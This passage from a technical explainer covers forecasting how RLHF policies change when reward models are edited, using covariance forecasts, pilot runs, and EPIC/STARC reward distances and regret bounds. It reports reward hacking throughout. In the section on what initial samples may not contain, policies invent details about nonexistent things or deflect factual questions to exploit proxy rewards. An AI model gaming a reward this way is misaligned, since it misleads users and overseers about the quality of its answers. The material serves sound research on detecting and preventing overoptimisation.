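They then made eight edited versions of the reward model, changing how much it rewarded headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of external resources. For each edit, the researchers deleted a feature from existing answers and retrained the reward model on pairs of original and rewritten answers, shifting the preference labels towards or away from the original. A ninth version, retrained on the same pairs without the shift, served as a control. They trained each parent for another 200 steps with each of the nine versions,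 for a total of 54 runs.

Before these runs, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every parent and fixed their forecasts. They compared the covariance method with a rival that measures the drop in score when someone deletes a feature from an answer and leaves the rest unchanged. The rival method multiplies the changes in these drops by the covariances between features.

Two of the eight edits made answers grow uncontrollably long, with 48% and 30% of answers reaching the length limit. The researchers had decided in advance to exclude such cases from the main analysis. Measuring four formatting features for each of the remaining six edits gave 24 changes to predict, of which 20 had the same predicted direction for all six parents. All 20 predictions were correct over steps 160 to 200. The price method also got all 20 right, so the two methods differed only in how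 well they predicted the size of the changes.

| Feature | Change explained by covariance | Change explained by prices |
|---|---|---|
| Headings and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three, in standardised units | 82% | 50% |

A forecast that explains 0% does no better than predicting no change. The price method failed on length because length can't be deleted without deleting something else, so the method couldn't assign it a value. A reward model that gives higher scores for headings may also start giving higher scores to the longer answers that contain them. The covariance method captures this effect because it uses the whole change in score.

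The 82% makes the method look slightly better than it would be in practice. The researchers fitted κ separately for each feature after seeing the results, so only the relative sizes were true forecasts. Many of the directions were also easy to guess, since rewarding headings more should produce more headings.

In a harder test, the researchers replaced the reward model with better ones: two Qwen reward models, trained on 20,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, and a Llama reward model trained on 20,000. This time, they kept the values of κ from the earlier runs. For three parents, their predictions were correct for all seven directions that were the same for every parent, and explained 66% of the standardised change. The price method explained only 30%, even with refitted coefficients. With the Llama reward model, the policy added about three times as many headings as predicted.

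The method also worked with GRPO, where it explained 75% of the change, compared with 55% for prices. To match GRPO's standardisation, the forecast first divides each reward model's scores on a prompt by their standard deviation.

In theory, the same formula also describes small changes in the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective, with κ = 1/β. κ would then be 200 in these runs, but the fitted values were only 41 to 49. When the researchers varied β in longer runs, the early response hardly changed, and the later response levelled off below the level expected from 1/β. The covariance therefore describes the policy's early changes better than its final state.

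### Forecasting quality

The feature f can also be an answer's gold reward. Suppose the four answers in the example have gold rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their covariance with the score changes is −0.01, so the new reward model should make answers longer and slightly worse. Forecasting gold reward requires a trusted judge to score the samples, whereas forecasting length only requires counting tokens.

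The experiments also tracked the gap between proxy and gold reward, both in standardised units. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) call this gap "rent" in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, after the economic term for income not backed by anything of value. In their earlier runs in the same set-up, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was rent, while gold reward levelled off.

Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the six edits closely matched the actual ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for rent and 0.89 for gold reward. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation for rent had fallen to −0.77. The table shows the gold reward results for two of the edits and two of the replacement reward models.

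| New reward model | Covariance with gold reward | Change in gold reward, steps 20–30 | Change in gold reward, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays less for headings, more for lists | 0.011 | 0.010 | −0.220 |
| Pays more for headings, less for lists | −0.011 | −0.015 | −0.064 |
| Llama, 20,000 pairs | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.068 |
| Qwen, 80,000 pairs | 0.062 | 0.071 | 0.273 |

The edit with the best forecast was slightly better than the control at first but ended up the worst of the six. By then, the policy's formatting and length had still changed roughly as forecast, but its quality had moved in an unexpected direction. The same reversal occurred when the researchers equalised the spread of the reward models' scores and when they used GRPO, so neither the score scale nor RLOO explains it.

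The three replacement reward models kept their predicted order to the end. According to the study, none of them reduced the reward for headings, whereas the policy had moved furthest from its starting point after edits that reduced it. The size of the effects may also matter, because large differences are harder to reverse and the smallest forecast change in rent among the replacements was more than three times the largest among the six edits. Three reward models would also match their predicted order by chance one time in six.

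A forecast can fail because the covariance changes during training. In a separate set of runs, the researchers recalculated it on the policies' answers at step 400. After a cut in the reward for formatting, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled at β = 0.02 but had changed sign at β = 0.005. They recommend repeating the calculation at a checkpoint, which can reveal such a change but can't predict it before training.

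The method also predicts rent better than it predicts policy improvement. The researchers applied it to 13 earlier modifications of the reward, such as length penalties and random checks by a stronger judge. The rank correlation between predicted and observed changes at step 100 was 0.97 for rent but only 0.40 for gold reward. Rent can fall because the policy gains less proxy reward, even if its answers don't improve.

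### What the initial samples may not contain

The forecast covers only answers that appear in the sample. If the policy learns a new way to exploit the reward model at step 100, 16 answers per prompt from step 0 may contain no example of it. Learned exploits can also differ greatly between reward models. Wang and colleagues compared two proxy reward models with matched accuracy, one of which favoured confident details and the other displays of diligence. In probes, policies trained on the first made up details about nonexistent things 97% to 100% of the time, while those trained on the second deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions. Measuring both behaviours in advance would require knowing to look for them and finding at least some examples in the samples.

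*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when reward hacking will begin without starting the run. It argues that samples from the initial policy aren't enough, because a policy that rarely hacks at first may discover an exploit and amplify it quickly. The onset also depends on several parts of the training recipe, so its method learns from earlier reference runs as well.

Earlier runs can also be used to predict a whole policy. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, combine policies that were already trained on other rewards. By the earlier exp(r/β) formula for the policy that maximises the penalised objective, the optimal policy for a new reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ satisfies

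log π = log π_ref + w₁·log(π₁/π_ref) + w₂·log(π₂/π_ref) + a constant for each prompt,

where π₁ and π₂ are the optimal policies for r₁ and r₂. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer a probability of 0.10, π₁ gives it 0.20 and π₂ gives it 0.05. With equal weights of ½, the doubling and the halving cancel out, and the answer stays at 0.10 before the probabilities are rescaled.

Hamidieh and colleagues estimate the weights from samples, which requires no further reinforcement learning. The formula is exact only if the new reward is a combination of the old ones and the old policies are optimal. The first condition may not hold, because a new reward model may make mistakes that no combination of the old ones contains. The second did not hold in the 54-run experiment, where the policies were still far from the optimum after 200 steps.

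### Short pilot runs

One forecasting method is to train the policy in a pilot run for a small part of the planned time and extrapolate from the result. This has worked fairly well with verifiable rewards on mathematics. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted curves to the first 30% of training steps, and the curves closely matched the rest. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the next 8,000. It first compared design choices in runs of up to 4,000 GPU-hours, partly because some designs became unstable in longer runs.

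Early results don't always show which curve to fit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two formulas to results up to step 200 and then continued training to step 350. The run on mathematics alone kept improving roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. The run on mathematics and code levelled off, and the logarithmic formula increasingly overestimated its scores. Results on single benchmarks were also less stable than their average, so a pilot may predict overall improvement better than improvement on the one task a developer cares about.

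With learned rewards, overoptimisation can also make quality fall after a promising start. In the 54-run experiment, the edits' observed ranking by rent at step 25 had a rank correlation of −0.77 with their ranking at step 200. A developer who stopped each run after 30 steps would have ranked the edits almost backwards, even with perfect measurements.

Fitting a curve to the pilot might reveal the decline in advance, but small measurement errors can greatly change the estimated peak. Take reward model A from the earlier example of crossing curves, whose gold reward peaks at a KL of 28. A pilot that stops at a KL of 4 should show a gain of 1.78. Even if the coefficient α is known exactly, measuring the gain 0.1 too low moves the estimated peak to a KL of 13, and measuring it 0.1 too high moves the peak to 77.

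### What each cheap test costs and misses

Benchmark accuracy, a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers, and reward variance all take less compute to measure than a pilot run. Each covers part of what determines the first change in quality, which is the covariance between score and gold reward. This covariance is the correlation between the two multiplied by their standard deviations. Accuracy on the policy's own answers roughly indicates the correlation, and reward variance gives the standard deviation of the scores.

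Suppose reward model A has a correlation of 0.6 with gold reward and a standard deviation of 0.5, while B has a correlation of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.9. If the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, the covariances are 0.30 for A and 0.36 for B. Under RLOO, B should improve the policy faster at first, although A would probably score higher on an accuracy test. Under GRPO, which removes the difference in standard deviation, A should improve the policy faster.

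| Test | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Scores on a fixed, labelled set of answers | Score gaps and how the reward model treats this policy's answers |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Samples from the policy and labels from a trusted judge | Score gaps and answers that the policy learns to write later |
| Reward variance | Samples from the policy, with no labels | Whether the scores are correct |
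| Covariance with gold reward | Samples from the policy and gold scores | Changes in the covariance during training |
| 30-step pilot | A short training run for each reward model | Late declines and reversals |

The covariance forecast used 3,200 answers per parent, and any number of reward models can score the same answers. With the settings of the 54 runs, a 30-step pilot generates 15,360 answers for each reward model and also requires updating the policy. The 54 runs took about 770 GPU-hours, or about 14 each, so 30 of the 200 steps would take about two GPU-hours. A pilot is practical for a model this small, but the extra compute it needs over the forecast grows with the size of the policy and the number of reward models.

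A pilot includes the effects of the optimiser, the software and the shared weights, so it would reveal a broken tokenizer or an unstable run that no calculation on the initial samples could detect. The covariance forecast is more useful for shortening a long list of reward models before running any pilots.

### Distances between reward functions

A more general approach measures how far a learned reward function is from the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) because a policy trained on a flawed reward can still behave well, which hides the flaw. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. A policy that can reach A behaves perfectly. If A becomes unavailable, the policy chooses C, the worst outcome.

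Their EPIC distance (short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) first removes a class of differences called potential shaping, which can't change the optimal policy. If we treat a whole answer as one action, this amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score. The distance is then

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of situations, called the coverage distribution. D is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and 1 for exactly opposite rewards. The scores 1, 2, 3, 6 and 1, 2, 3, 3.1 from the earlier example rank four answers identically, but their correlation is 0.83 and their EPIC distance is 0.29. EPIC therefore detects a difference in score gaps that accuracy misses.

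Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret, the true reward lost by using the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. With finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1, the regret is at most

16·K·‖R‖·D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K has to be large enough that neither optimal policy makes any move more than K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. If a policy learns to do something that the coverage distribution almost never includes, K is enormous and the guarantee is useless.

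They demonstrated this in a simulated maze with a reward called Mirage. It equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the truth and the true return of policies trained on it, where values closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for training | Distance on an expert's moves | Distance on a mixture of expert and random moves | True return after training |
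|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward on the expert's moves, yet it trained a terrible policy. Adding random moves exposed the problem because some of them came near the distant spot. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that wider coverage makes EPIC score learned rewards on situations outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

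*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance removes all differences that don't affect how a reward ranks policies in a given environment, puts the rewards on the same scale and measures how far apart they are. It is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way.

Let J(π) be the true return of policy π, and suppose the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. For any STARC distance d, there is a constant U for the environment such that

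J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U·(J_max − J_min)·d.

Switching to a policy that scores higher on the learned reward can therefore lose only a limited share of the available range of true return. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the worst loss, so when the distance is large, at least one such switch loses a lot. EPIC provides neither guarantee in this form. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

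These guarantees assume finitely many states and actions and consider the worst possible policy. A language model has finitely many possible answers, but too many to enumerate, so a developer can only estimate the distance from samples. Even in a simulated robot arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 instead of 0, because sampling noise always increases the estimate. The distance could also be large only because the reward model misjudges gibberish that the policy would never write.

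Both distances compare what two rewards favour but ignore the overall scale of the scores. At a fixed β, that scale affects how far training moves the policy. The distance between the scores 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, 1, 2 is zero, but in the earlier three-answer example, training on them raised the true reward by 0.06 and 0.65 respectively.

### Why a small error doesn't guarantee low regret

Low average error on a reward model's training data is a weaker condition than a small distance, and it doesn't guarantee a good policy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound that shows what else is needed. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gap between a policy's average proxy reward and its average true reward is at most

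C·√L, with C = √(1 + χ²).

L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution of prompts and answers it was trained on. χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the policy's answers have moved from that distribution. The quantity 1 + χ² is the average squared ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the training distribution. The bound holds only if this average is finite, so the policy can't produce any answer that has zero probability under the training distribution.

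Suppose every ordinary answer has a true reward of 0.6, and the reward model scores all of them correctly. One bad answer has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 1. If that answer makes up one in 10,000 training answers, the mean squared error is 0.0001 and its square root is 0.01. Reinforcement learning then raises the bad answer's probability to one half. The proxy reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8, while the true reward falls to 0.3. Here C is about 50, so the bound is about 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, which matches the gap between the proxy and true rewards.

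Limiting regret requires good coverage of both the policy trained on the reward model and the best available policy. If the proxy reward is accurate for the trained policy but far too low for the best one, training may never find the best one.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a related result that starts from the correlation c between proxy and true reward under the initial policy. With both gains in standard deviations of the initial policy's rewards, and χ² now measured from that policy,

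true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − c²)·χ²)] / c.

If c is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1.5, the true gain is at least 0.375 when χ² is 4. When χ² is 9, the lower limit is −0.375, so the policy may have become worse.

Both bounds become uninformative at the distances typical of RLHF. χ² grows much faster than the KL divergence, since 1 + χ² is always at least exp(KL). Even if the reward model learned from the initial policy's answers to the same prompts, a KL of 10 makes C at least 148. Because rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, the bound of Tang and colleagues is then informative only if the root-mean-square error is below 0.007. Collecting new preferences on the policy's answers during training lowers C directly where the initial samples are least informative.
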